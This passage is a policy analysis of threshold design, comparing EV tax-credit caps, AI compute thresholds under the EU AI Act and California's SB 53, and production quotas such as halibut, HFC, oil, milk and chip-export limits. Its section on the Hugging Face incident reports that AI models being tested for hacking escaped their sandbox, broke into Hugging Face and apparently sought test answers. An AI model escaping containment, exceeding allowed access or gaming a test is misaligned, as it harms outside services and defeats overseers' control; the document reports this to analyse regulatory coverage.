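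To find out who gained, Sallee compared Prius prices with those of similar cars, allowing for weekly changes in the market, petrol prices and dealers' stocks. In the draft's main estimate, an extra dollar of federal credit raised the price by 2.5 cents, so buyers kept almost all of it. When Sallee estimated each period separately, prices fell by about 21 cents per dollar as the credit declined. The published version, *The Surprising Incidence of Tax Credits for the Toyota Prius* (Sallee, 2011), concludes that buyers captured the whole benefit. This was surprising because Toyota could not build enough cars to meet demand and could presumably have charged more. Sallee attributes the result to customers having to search for a car, which links the price a maker charges today to what it can charge later.

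A maker's incentive to wait depends on how much of the subsidy it keeps. In the $375 million example, a maker that kept 2.5% would gain about $9 million by crossing the threshold a day later. Tesla probably kept more. Mathews (2025) reports in *This isn't the first time Tesla has lost the EV tax credit* that Tesla cut prices by $2,000 when the credit fell by $3,750. If it had borne the same share of the whole loss, its part of the $375 million would be $200 million. Even $9 million is several times the cost of holding 5,000 cars for two weeks.

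### The penalty for reaching the cap first

A cap for each manufacturer penalises the companies that did most to achieve the law's aim. From April 2020, buyers of a GM electric car got no federal credit, while buyers of a competing model from a company that had sold fewer could still get $7,500. Tesla, GM and Nissan complained of this disadvantage, and a coalition including the leading makers campaigned in 2017 to remove the cap, but that year's tax reform left it in place.

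Lohawala estimated the design's effect on sales with a model of the car market based on registrations in 30 states from 2011 to 2017. Two-year simulations compared a sales cap for each maker against fixed end dates. Under a cap of 120,000 cars, chosen to suit the smaller sample, both Tesla and GM limited sales in the first year to keep the subsidy in the second. Tesla's simulated first-year sales were 16,450 cars instead of about 42,900.

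For the same public spending, the cap produced 18% fewer additional electric cars than separate end dates for each maker, and about 14% fewer than a single end date for the whole market. Most of the 18% gap comes from higher spending. Over the two years, the cap led to only 3% fewer additional cars than separate end dates, but the government spent 18% more under the cap because Tesla and GM stayed eligible.

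The simulated delay is probably too large, because firms in the model can reduce sales only by raising prices, while a real company could ship fewer cars. In the simulation, the Tesla Model S costs $13,500 more than it would with no subsidy, which Lohawala calls unconvincing. The result also depends on the cap: Tesla crosses a cap of 110,000 anyway, and at 150,000 neither company has to hold back sales.

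The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 replaced the sales cap with a single end date of 2032 and made Tesla and GM eligible again, subject to new conditions such as assembly in North America. Manufacturers could no longer delay the end of the credit by selling less, and the top sellers no longer lost it before their rivals. Congress later moved the end date up to September 2025.

### Caps shared by an industry

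No single firm controlled the total that triggered cuts in California's and Germany's solar subsidies. The California Solar Initiative, which began in 2007, paid a rebate for each watt of new solar panels. The rebate fell in ten steps as cumulative capacity grew, with a separate count for each of three utility areas. One of the middle steps cut the rebate for homes from $1.90 to $1.55 a watt, so the owner of a 5-kilowatt system got $1,750 less by applying just after the step than just before it. A household that held off would hardly delay the step, so everyone had reason to apply early.

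Cutting a subsidy in small steps limits what anyone can gain by hurrying. In Germany, the guaranteed price for power from new solar systems fell by 15% on 1 January 2012. Developers installed about 3 gigawatts in December 2011, out of 7.5 gigawatts that year. Later in 2012, Germany changed to monthly cuts whose size depended on recent installations. The cut was usually 1%, rising to 2.8% if the industry built much more than planned. A month's delay then cost a developer a few percent at most, and an industry-wide rush led to faster cuts afterwards. This adjustment worked like a flow trigger, since the cuts shrank again when building slowed.

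The same reform added a stock trigger, under which support for new systems would end once total subsidised capacity reached 52 gigawatts. Every developer then risked losing the guaranteed price entirely, on a date that depended mainly on how much others built. Parliament abolished the cap in mid-2020, when total capacity was only a gigawatt or two below it. According to Lohawala, Norway had planned to end its electric-car incentives after 2018 or at 50,000 cars, but extended them after reaching 50,000 in early 2015. A company close to a stock trigger may therefore gain more by lobbying than by adjusting its sales.

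### What carries over to AI duties

One day's delay was worth so much under the electric-car schedule because the reductions depended on the quarter in which the 200,000th sale fell. If they had instead begun a fixed number of days after that sale, a day's delay would have been worth about $4 million instead of $375 million. California's revenue test for AI developers has the same weakness over a longer period, because it uses calendar years. A company that ends the year just under $500 million avoids the heavier duties for a whole year, which would save it $40 million if the duties cost that much annually. Under a monthly check, such as the one in the federal FRONTIER Act bill, a one-day delay could save at most a month's cost, or about $3.3 million.

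A carmaker also gives up very little by waiting. It can hold back its last few thousand cars for a few days and sell them in July at the same price, or ship some to another country. An AI developer whose next model would cross a compute threshold has to postpone or shrink the whole model to stay below it. Moving the work abroad doesn't reduce the count, since a model's training compute is the same wherever the chips are. The evidence from carmakers is therefore a better guide to revenue thresholds, where a firm can shift a contract by a week, than to compute thresholds.

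Losing a subsidy and taking on a duty can create the same incentive to delay, but AI developers have far less to gain from delaying their present duties. The total value of the tax credit grew with every car sold, whereas the cost of a safety framework or an audit depends much less on a developer's sales. Even with hundreds of millions of dollars of its customers' credits at stake, the evidence suggests Tesla delayed by only days or weeks, if at all.

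The buyers' rush has no obvious counterpart in AI rules, because an AI company's customers do not lose $7,500 each when its reporting duties begin. Customers would have a reason to hurry only if the rule exempted existing models or contracts, or if the developer passed on a large cost.

AI thresholds also affect the leading companies first, but legislators usually intend this. They want the developers with the most powerful models to have the heaviest duties, whereas the subsidy cap withdrew help from the companies that had sold the most electric cars. In both cases the leaders can complain that a rival just below the threshold avoids the cost, but the complaint is weaker when the cost is a few million dollars a year than when it is $7,500 on every car.

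## Cumulative training compute as a trigger for AI duties

A compute trigger can take effect while a model is still in training, months before the developer has anything to sell. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both work this way, with different thresholds and consequences. Lawmakers also had to decide which computation counts, and that choice can determine whether a model meets the threshold.

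### From the first day of training

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative compute has "high-impact capabilities", on a par with the most advanced models, and so carries systemic risk. Under *Article 52*, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will meet it. In the same notice, the provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. If the Commission is not convinced, the classification stands. A provider gains little by staying silent, because the Commission can also classify models it learns about in other ways.

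The duty to give notice in advance rests on the Act's reasoning, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, that training takes considerable planning and providers allocate the compute up front. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), estimates that a developer can usually be sure of crossing the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins. Since developers have two weeks to give notice, the deadline would fall between a week before the run starts and a week after. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the Commission's draft and final guidelines, also indicates that notice may be due before training is complete.

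The regulator can learn little about the model's risks from a notice that early, because there is no model to test yet. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend three notices: one when the company settles its compute allocation, a fuller one after training and another when the model is final. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the provider's other duties apply from the start of pre-training and continue through every later phase.

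SB 53 has no comparable notice. Its trigger is being a frontier developer, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations of compute. If that developer also passes the revenue test, it must publish and follow a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. The public report on each model is not due until the developer releases the model.

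The wording leaves a small gap during training. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. Read literally, a model that has used 6 × 10²⁵ of a planned 2 × 10²⁶ operations is not yet a frontier model, although its developer is already a frontier developer. The duty to report serious incidents covers only frontier models, so the developer might not have to report an incident at that stage.

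### Why an early trigger is harder to delay

Suppose a company starts training a model in March, finishes in June and plans to release it in September. If its duties began at release, it could postpone them for three months by releasing the model in December instead. It would lose some sales, but its staff could use the model throughout the delay. If its duties began when training started, the company would have to delay training until June to postpone them for as long, and everyone, including its own researchers, would get the model later.

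Whether a company profits from delay can depend on whether the duties start when it releases a model or when its training compute reaches a threshold. Suppose the duties cost $10 million a month, and the finished model would earn $5 million a month from customers and save the company $20 million a month by speeding up its research. If the duties start at release, holding the model back saves $10 million a month and loses only $5 million, because the company can still use the model for research. If they start at the compute threshold, the company has to postpone training to avoid them, which saves the same $10 million but loses $25 million.

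However, an early trigger depends on the developer's plan, which only the developer knows. A company might intend to stop at 8 × 10²⁵ operations, see good results and decide to continue to 1.5 × 10²⁶. Under SB 53, it would become a frontier developer as soon as it made that decision. In Europe, where the threshold is 10²⁵, the two-week period would likewise start on the day a company decided to extend a smaller run past that threshold. In both cases, a regulator would need the company's internal documents to check the date. An early trigger also doesn't affect a company that decides to stay below the threshold permanently.

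### What belongs in the total

Pre-training is the easiest part to count, and there are two ways to do it. The parameter-based method multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from), and then by six. Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the total is

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵.

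The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their running time and the speed they sustained. When Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product.

The JRC study puts one round of fine-tuning for Llama 3 at about 1% of the pre-training compute. SB 53 adds all later fine-tuning to the original total, whereas its predecessor, SB 1047, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 1047 covered a new model made by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered one. Deciding when a modified model should count as a new one involves labelling as much as adding up compute.

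Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying things and receiving a score, can take a larger share. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about 20% of total compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Much of the compute used in reinforcement learning goes to producing the attempts rather than adjusting the model afterwards. Their most extreme example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and learning from it took about 10¹¹. A rule that counted only the learning would miss more than 99% of the computation. The JRC study would count both, because the moves depended on what the program had learned so far and would have been much less useful for training a different one.

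Synthetic data, which AI models generate for use in training, causes more disagreement. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the compute used to generate it in the total, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, asked for synthetic data to be excluded. It argued that a generated dataset is rarely used whole in the final training mixture and that nobody can isolate the compute behind the part that is used. Erben and colleagues would exclude data that could just as well train another model but include data that a developer generates from the current state of the model in training.

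Industry and its critics disagree about whether to count discarded training runs. The Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI developers, recommended in 2024 that companies leave them out. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues for including them, because developers often train several versions and keep the best, so the rejected versions contributed to the result. This argument is convincing when a developer chooses among finished versions, but weaker for a run that crashed, which adds to the total without making the model more capable.

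The hardest item is a teacher model, a larger or stronger model whose outputs a developer uses to train another. This process, called distillation, can produce a model far better than its own training compute suggests. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission's guidelines include the teacher's compute in the distilled model's total. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose makers reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, from which V3 had learned. The example shows how low a total can look when it covers only the last stage, though the omission had nothing to do with a legal threshold.

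A developer cannot always find out how much compute was used to train a teacher model. Erben and colleagues examine the training of Tülu 405B, an open model whose developers collected answers from a pool of outside models and had another capable model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, grade them. Tülu's developers cannot know how much compute went into GPT-4o. Casper and colleagues accept reasonable estimates in such cases. They would also exempt models and datasets that anyone can download, unless the same developer released them recently, for instance in the previous six months.

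That exemption is one of their seven principles. The others are to count everything else that a project used, exempt work that only reduces risks to society, permit estimates, require an itemised report, set separate triggers for cost and compute, and update the rules regularly. Without the safety exemption, a developer near the threshold could avoid some duties by doing less safety training. This exemption is also the easiest principle to abuse, because much of the training that makes a model safer also makes it more useful. Casper and colleagues would therefore require a justification that an auditor can check.

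Developers sometimes train two copies of a model separately and merge them. A rule that counts all training compute would include the compute of both, although the merged model isn't twice as capable. Erben and colleagues warn that a strict count could discourage useful techniques like this, and that any fixed definition gives developers a reason to favour designs that meet its wording but defeat its purpose.

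### One model on both sides of the line

The next table shows an invented model under a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or 10 in the table's units.

| Stage | Compute (10²⁵ operations) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.2 | 7.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| Generating synthetic data | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Discarded runs | 1.0 | 11.5 |
| Training the teacher model | 6.0 | 17.5 |

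SB 53 names the items in the first three rows, which total 9.0, so on a narrow reading the model is not a frontier model. Adding the synthetic data puts it over the threshold. Under the JRC study's test, the total is 9.0 if the data could have trained any model and 10.5 if it depended on this one. Casper and colleagues would count 17.5, minus the compute for any work that only reduced risk.

Even with an agreed list, whether a developer has duties can depend on how compute is estimated. If the parameter-based method gives 9.0 and the hardware-based method gives 1.4 times as much, or 12.6, their geometric mean is about 10.6. The developer would have duties under the hardware-based estimate and the mean, but not under the parameter-based estimate.

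The JRC study also proposes that developers need not track minor operations in detail if these total less than 20% of the compute. Erben and colleagues argue that thresholds are set a factor of ten apart, so even a doubling matters little. That is reasonable for sorting models into broad classes, but less so for a law with a notch, where a model at 10.5 triggers duties and one at 9.9 does not. In the example, the synthetic data is only 14% of 10.5, so the developer could leave it out of the detailed count and report 9.0, unless the regulator asked about it.

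A rule-maker can prevent most of these disputes by publishing the list of items and the method before anyone starts training. An itemised report would still be useful, because a regulator who received a total of 9.0 would also see that the developer left out 8.5, and why.

### Why a fixed line does not stay in place

As companies spend more on training, more models cross any fixed threshold. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside analysts' estimates that only a few models exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 45 and 148 models will have exceeded that threshold by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 will have exceeded the European threshold of 10²⁵. They expect the number of new models over each threshold to rise every year. For a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so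 far, their median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

Better algorithms have the opposite effect. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that took 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 could be matched in 2027 by one that took 8 × 10²⁵, which SB 53 would not cover. Erben and colleagues describe a benchmark of school mathematics problems on which only models with about 34 billion parameters used to reach 80%. Using well-chosen synthetic data and about 2% more compute, researchers raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68%. Such small models are still less flexible than large ones across subjects, so one benchmark exaggerates the effect.

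The two trends don't cancel out. Rising budgets bring in models that were at the frontier two years earlier and may by then be ordinary, while efficiency gains let some of the newest and most capable models stay below the threshold. A regulator could therefore list more models each year and still miss the ones it most wanted to see. Erben and colleagues note that the industry has so far tended to use its efficiency gains to train larger models, which would keep the best ones above the threshold.

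Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If so, SB 53's duties would not apply to most new models from one of the leading developers, however capable they were. A company with even one model above that threshold is still a frontier developer, but its framework and reports need to cover only the models above it.

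California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first yearly recommendations on the definitions as due by 1 January 2027. The statute directs the department that writes them to prefer definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. A compute threshold is easier to apply before training than most measures of ability, so it may be hard to replace.

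### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their closed test environment to outside software libraries. They used it to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI tools, apparently to look for the test answers. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. According to OpenAI, the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

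SB 53, the country's first frontier AI law, was in force in California, but it did not require OpenAI to report the incident. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. In November 2026, the state's review of its AI laws found that the incident was out of scope because of the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

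KQED gives different reasons. It reports that the law requires developers to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute's exclusion is narrower, covering only a model that deceives its developer during a test designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking. The harm requirement is a stronger reason a report might not be required. If nobody is killed or injured, an incident must either cause catastrophic harm, which for property means more than $1 billion in damage, or involve deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk.

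Both explanations can be correct, because a reportable incident requires both a frontier model and a serious enough event. A threshold of 10²⁵ would probably have brought the models under the law, but OpenAI could still have had nothing to report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the incident was reportable under the EU AI Act. That Act has the lower compute threshold but also its own definition of a serious incident, so the threshold alone may not explain the different result.

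The gap matters more for SB 53 than it would for a law that set safety standards. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes the act's aim as generating evidence about AI risks to guide later policy, and the act generates no evidence about models it doesn't cover. An earlier version of the bill also covered models below the compute threshold. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists their exclusion among the amendments that answered opponents' concerns.

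California may now rely less on its compute threshold. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces proposals for wider incident reporting and baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow. A duty that applies to every developer gives nobody a reason to stay below a threshold, but it also covers the small companies that the threshold was meant to exempt.

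### A model below the line is not evidence of avoidance

A developer that trained a model with a total of 9 × 10²⁵ operations may have stopped short to escape the law. It may also have run out of chips, found a better algorithm, put its money into reinforcement learning or wanted a smaller model that costs less to run. A regulator who saw only the total could not tell which of these had happened.

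There appears to be no publicly documented case of a developer holding a training run below a legal threshold to avoid the duties. Erben et al. and Casper et al. warn about the incentive but do not show that anyone has acted on it. The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026, few companies train models of this size, and they publish little about their compute. Proof would probably have to come from planning documents or an employee.

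Anthropic's conduct suggests that it did not design its models to avoid California's threshold. The company disclosed that most of its 2026 models fell below the threshold, and its own draft bill would set one ten times lower, which would cover many of them. Anthropic may have other reasons to want that bill, which would override the state laws, but a company that had designed its models to avoid the threshold would have little reason to point out that they fell below it.

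### Whether to lower the line to 10²⁵

Anthropic argues for the lower figure because it would cover more models. It had warned early on about powerful models below 10²⁶, and McCandlish's statement indicates that the warning applies to Anthropic's own models. A federal threshold of 10²⁵ would also match the European one. Developers that sell in both markets already have to work out whether their models exceed it, so they would have little new to measure.

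David Sacks, the investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that the lower threshold would catch start-ups. The cost of compute partly supports his objection. Performing 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours on chips that sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At an assumed $2 an hour, that costs $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Ten times as much compute costs about $140 million. SB 1047 drew a similar distinction by pairing 10²⁶ operations with a cost of more than $100 million.

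The number of start-ups with new duties would depend on which other tests accompany the compute threshold. If California changed only the compute threshold in SB 53, a small company with a $14 million model would have to publish a basic report on it and disclose critical incidents, but would not need a safety framework until it met the revenue test. Anthropic's June framework would exempt the company entirely unless it also met a test for AI revenue or research spending. Sacks's objection is therefore much stronger against a compute threshold alone than against Anthropic's proposed combination.

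Erben and colleagues raise a different objection, which a revenue test doesn't fully resolve. In 2025 they recommended that the EU raise its threshold to 10²⁶, because 10²⁵ would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. A regulator can properly evaluate only a limited number of models, so they suggest concentrating on the 10 to 20 most advanced. But they assumed that the most advanced models would be above 10²⁶. If most of a leading developer's models are below it, the regulator's shorter list would leave out important models.

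The lower threshold also changes which developers have reason to limit their training compute. A developer planning a model of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations can get below 10²⁶ by giving up a sixth of the compute. It would have to give up more than nine-tenths to get below 10²⁵, and the model would no longer compete with the best. Companies planning models slightly above 10²⁵ would instead have reason to stay below the threshold. They have less money for compliance, but an exemption based on revenue or spending would remove most of that reason.

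## Production quotas and the races, stockpiles and inflated baselines they produced

A quota limits the activity itself, whereas today's AI laws let a developer train as large a model as it likes if it accepts the duties they impose. Fishing regulators, the European Union and the oil exporters' cartel OPEC have set quotas, and in January 2025 the United States issued one for AI chips. When a quota is tight, an extra unit of allowance can be worth a lot of money, so companies have far more reason to act early than under a reporting rule.

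### Alaska's halibut race

Before 1995, regulators set a single yearly catch limit for all the halibut boats off Alaska. Any fish one crew left could be caught by another, so every owner wanted to catch as much as possible before the fleet reached the limit. More boats joined, the fleet caught fish faster and regulators kept shortening the season. Knapp reports in *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program* that the fishery was eventually open for only two or three 24-hour periods a year. In those few days the boats landed about 43 million pounds, and they often went over the limit.

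The Alaska Commercial Fisheries Entry Commission notes that the short openings sometimes caused safety problems, particularly for small vessels in bad weather. A skipper who stayed in port could lose a large part of the year's income. Crews also cut loose tangled gear, which kept killing fish.

In 1995 the government replaced the race with individual quotas, giving each qualifying owner a percentage of the yearly limit. *Development of the Individual Fishing Quota Program* (Pautzke and Oliver, 1997) records that the regional fishery council had deliberated for fourteen years. The total catch was still limited, but owners no longer lost fish to faster boats. The season now ran from March to November. Knapp found that crews became smaller and that more of the halibut reached customers fresh.

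The fishery then consolidated. *Design Features of a Catch Share Plan for Commercial Halibut and Sablefish* reports that halibut vessels fell from 2,057 to 1,090 and quota holders from 4,829 to 2,772. In 2010 the smaller fleet landed 99% of the catch limit.

Halibut might have been an unusual case, so Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, looked at 39 American fisheries. Catch shares are quotas that secure part of the total catch for particular fishers. Because a season can also lengthen when fish prices or stocks change, they matched each fishery that adopted catch shares with a similar one that did not, and compared the two before and after the change. They estimated the average effect first from all the data together, then by combining separate estimates for each pair. Both methods gave strong evidence that catch shares lengthen the season.

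Smith told Mongabay's *Protecting fish and fishers* (2017) that this was the first broad, systematic evidence of the effect. Kaczan noted an exception in fisheries with several species, where crews may hurry to catch the minor ones to leave more time for the valuable ones. The study left out fisheries without monthly catch records, including Alaskan crab.

### Stockpiling before Europe's HFC limits

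Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are used mainly in refrigerators and air conditioners, and most are powerful greenhouse gases. In April 2014 the EU adopted a law limiting the quantity of HFCs that companies could put on its market from 1 January 2015. The limit would fall in steps to 21% of its starting level by 2030. Gas that a company imported in 2014 needed no quota, even if the company sold it years later.

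Importers had more than eight months to prepare. The European Environment Agency's *Fluorinated greenhouse gases 2014* (2015) puts bulk HFC imports in 2014 at 122,781 tonnes, about 58,000 tonnes (just over 90%) more than in 2013. Production within the EU, which was much smaller than imports, fell by about 15% in the same year.

The agency attributes the increase largely to stockpiling and gives two further reasons. Newcomers to the trade could expect only small quotas, so 2014 was their last chance to import freely. The new system may also have alerted companies that had previously failed to report their imports, in which case part of the rise reflects fuller reporting rather than higher imports. The number of reporting companies tripled to 468, although many of the new ones imported finished equipment, which the bulk figure excludes. EFCTC (2016), a trade body for fluorocarbon producers,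 wrote that stockpiles might amount to tens of thousands of tonnes and called for prompt checks. Its members had a commercial interest in keeping undeclared gas off the market, but the official figures are consistent with its estimate.

Cooling Post's *HFC supply within the EU drops by 29%* puts 2015 HFC supply at the equivalent of 183.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, down 29% from 2014 but nearly 12% above 2013. These percentages imply that supply in 2014 was about 90 million tonnes higher than in 2013, a difference equal to half a year's supply at the 2015 rate. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *EU: huge stockpiling of HFCs* reports a belief that the stockpile had kept refrigerant prices from rising as experts predicted. Prices rose steeply in 2017, shortly before the limit fell from 93% to 63% of its starting level.

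The stockpile therefore seems to have delayed the shortage without making the law ineffective. Under the original schedule, companies could put about 1,460 million tonnes on the market between 2015 and 2030. Another 90 million tonnes would add about 6%. A regulator could prevent even that increase by requiring companies to declare their stocks on the first day and deducting them from later quotas.

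The EU based its first quotas on what each company had reported for 2009 to 2012, before importers began to stockpile, so they did not earn larger quotas by rushing.

### OPEC's reserves

Quotas are also vulnerable when companies or countries can still change the figures that will determine their shares. OPEC began setting production quotas for its members in the early 1980s. Over the next few years, several members reported far larger oil reserves than before. Oil & Gas Journal's *Market gives OPEC opportunity to improve oil reserves data* lists increases totalling 237 billion barrels: 26 billion in Kuwait in 1984, 64 billion in the United Arab Emirates and 34 billion in Iran in 1986, 28 billion in Iraq in 1987, and 85 billion in Saudi Arabia in 1988.

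The journal gives one now-common explanation, which is that members reported larger reserves to get larger quotas, since a country's quota depended partly on its reserves. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Estimated Oil Reserves, Selected OPEC Countries, 1980-1991* favours this explanation, noting that the increases came suddenly, while prices were falling and without any significant new fields. It uses American government data, which show the same pattern but with different dates and amounts. In those data, Iraq's reserves rose from 47 to 100 billion barrels in 1988.

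The rival explanation is that the earlier figures were too low. Foreign companies ran most of these fields until the 1970s and had little reason to report more oil than they planned to pump. When governments took over the fields, their own engineers revised the estimates. An independent audit published in 2019 supports this explanation for Saudi Arabia. It put the country's reserves at more than 260 billion barrels, about the same as after the 1988 increase, although the country had pumped some 90 billion barrels in between. The explanation is more doubtful for Kuwait. In 2006 the newsletter Petroleum Intelligence Weekly reported on internal documents that put the country's reserves at about 48 billion barrels, roughly half the official figure.

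It is also unclear how much reserve figures affected the quotas. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's challenge*, the quotas OPEC agreed around 1990 were compromises based on past production. If so, a higher reserve figure could help a member argue for a larger quota but did not guarantee one. A member might still have raised its figure to avoid negotiating at a disadvantage to a neighbour that had raised its own.

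Something similar happened in 2010. Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's reserves reflect politics* reports that Iraq, which had no quota at the time, raised its estimate of its oil reserves from 115 to 143 billion barrels. Within days, Iran raised its own from 138 to 150 billion. Other members were expecting Iraq to accept a quota again, which would mean making room for its oil. The timing suggests both countries had quota negotiations in mind, but it doesn't show that either figure was false.

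A quota based on oil reserves would be easier to manipulate than one based on output, because outsiders can count the tankers leaving a port but cannot easily check an estimate of oil underground. A government can also raise its reserve figure at almost no cost, whereas raising production requires wells and lowers the price of oil.

### Milk quotas at the end of the year

The EU limited milk production from 1984 to 2015. Each farm had a quota for the year from April to March, and could owe a levy on every kilogram above it. The levy was 27.83 cents a kilogram in the final years. If a dairy paid 30 cents, a farmer who owed the levy kept about 2 cents on each extra kilogram, which would not cover the feed.

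The levy applied only to milk delivered above the quota, which made the quota a kink in a farm's costs. A farm with a quota of 500,000 kilograms that delivered 510,000 owed at most €2,783. The count reset to zero on 1 April, and a farmer close to the limit in February could stop milking some cows early, feed milk to calves or lease another farm's unused quota.

Farmers owed the levy only if their country exceeded its national quota, because farms that produced less than their quota could offset those that produced more. In March a farmer therefore had to guess how much everyone else had produced. If the country stayed within its quota, extra milk earned the full price.

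The EU confirmed in 2008 that its milk quotas would end on 31 March 2015. Cows first give milk at about two years old, so farmers who wanted to expand that spring had to raise the extra animals beforehand. Many did, and accepted the levy on milk produced over quota. The levy came to about €818 million across twelve countries in the final quota year, twice as much as the year before. Irish milk deliveries rose by 13% in 2015.

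Dutch farmers also enlarged their herds, and the extra manure pushed the country over its phosphate limit. On 2 July 2015 the Dutch government announced that it would allocate phosphate rights based on the number of cows each farm had that day. Farmers who bought cows after the announcement got no rights for them, but those who had expanded earlier kept most of their advantage.

The original milk quotas used an older baseline, a farm's deliveries in 1981, 1982 or 1983, depending on the country. Farmers had little opportunity to inflate these figures, but some had accepted public money to stop selling milk for five years and had no deliveries in the baseline year, so they got no quota when they wanted to start again. One of them, a Dutch farmer called Mulder, challenged the rule. In 1988 the European Court of Justice held that the EU could not exclude these farmers for having taken part in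 its own scheme.

### The 2025 caps on AI chip exports

In the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that licenses sensitive exports, issued a quota on AI chip exports to most of the world. Eighteen close allies were exempt, while China and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect to be refused chips.

BIS (2025) measured the chips by total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's top speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a TPP of about 15,800. The table converts the main limits into H100s.

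| Limit | TPP | H100 equivalent | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country | 790 million | 50,000 | All licences from 2025 to 2027 |
| Each approved company, per country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | Chips installed at the time |
| Each small buyer, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 | Deliveries in a calendar year |

The country cap was a stock trigger. BIS would add up the chips it had licensed for a country since the start of 2025 and refuse further applications once the total reached the cap. BIS described the cap as a limit on the installed base, but under this method a chip that broke would presumably still have counted. For approved companies, by contrast, chips that failed or that the company resold no longer counted. The exemption for small buyers was a flow trigger that reset every January.

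All the buyers in a country without approved status shared one cap, as the halibut boats had. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) included a public dashboard for the amount licensed so far, so everyone could have seen how much of the cap was left. Each licence application needed a purchase order, which would discourage companies from reserving chips they had no plan to buy. But the order could be conditional on getting the licence, so a company might still risk little by claiming early. A company could avoid the race by qualifying as an approved buyer, because its chips would then count towards its own limit instead of the country's.

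A small buyer could take 1,700 chips in December and 1,700 more in January without a licence. BIS counted all deliveries to a corporate group together, but each independent company had its own exemption. Thirty such companies in one country could have imported 51,000 chips a year, more than the country's three-year allocation.

The start date also gave buyers some reason to hurry. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) delayed compliance until 15 May, four months after publication, to let companies study the rule and comment on it. BIS said exports would count towards the total from 1 January, but the rule's text referred to chips that BIS had licensed. Exports to many countries did not need licences before 15 May, so buyers there could reasonably have hoped that early deliveries would not count. Chinese companies had stocked up on chips before earlier export controls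 took effect.

No country could inflate a baseline, because every country got the same cap. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* criticised this because India would have the same allocation as the Solomon Islands. A country could double its allocation by giving the American government certain assurances. BIS had set no allocations beyond 2027. If buyers expected it to consider past purchases when setting later allocations, they had reason to use the whole cap even if they didn't need the chips.

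None of this had time to happen, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it (BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025)). Chip orders from that spring are a poor test of the rule's incentives, since demand for AI chips was growing quickly anyway.

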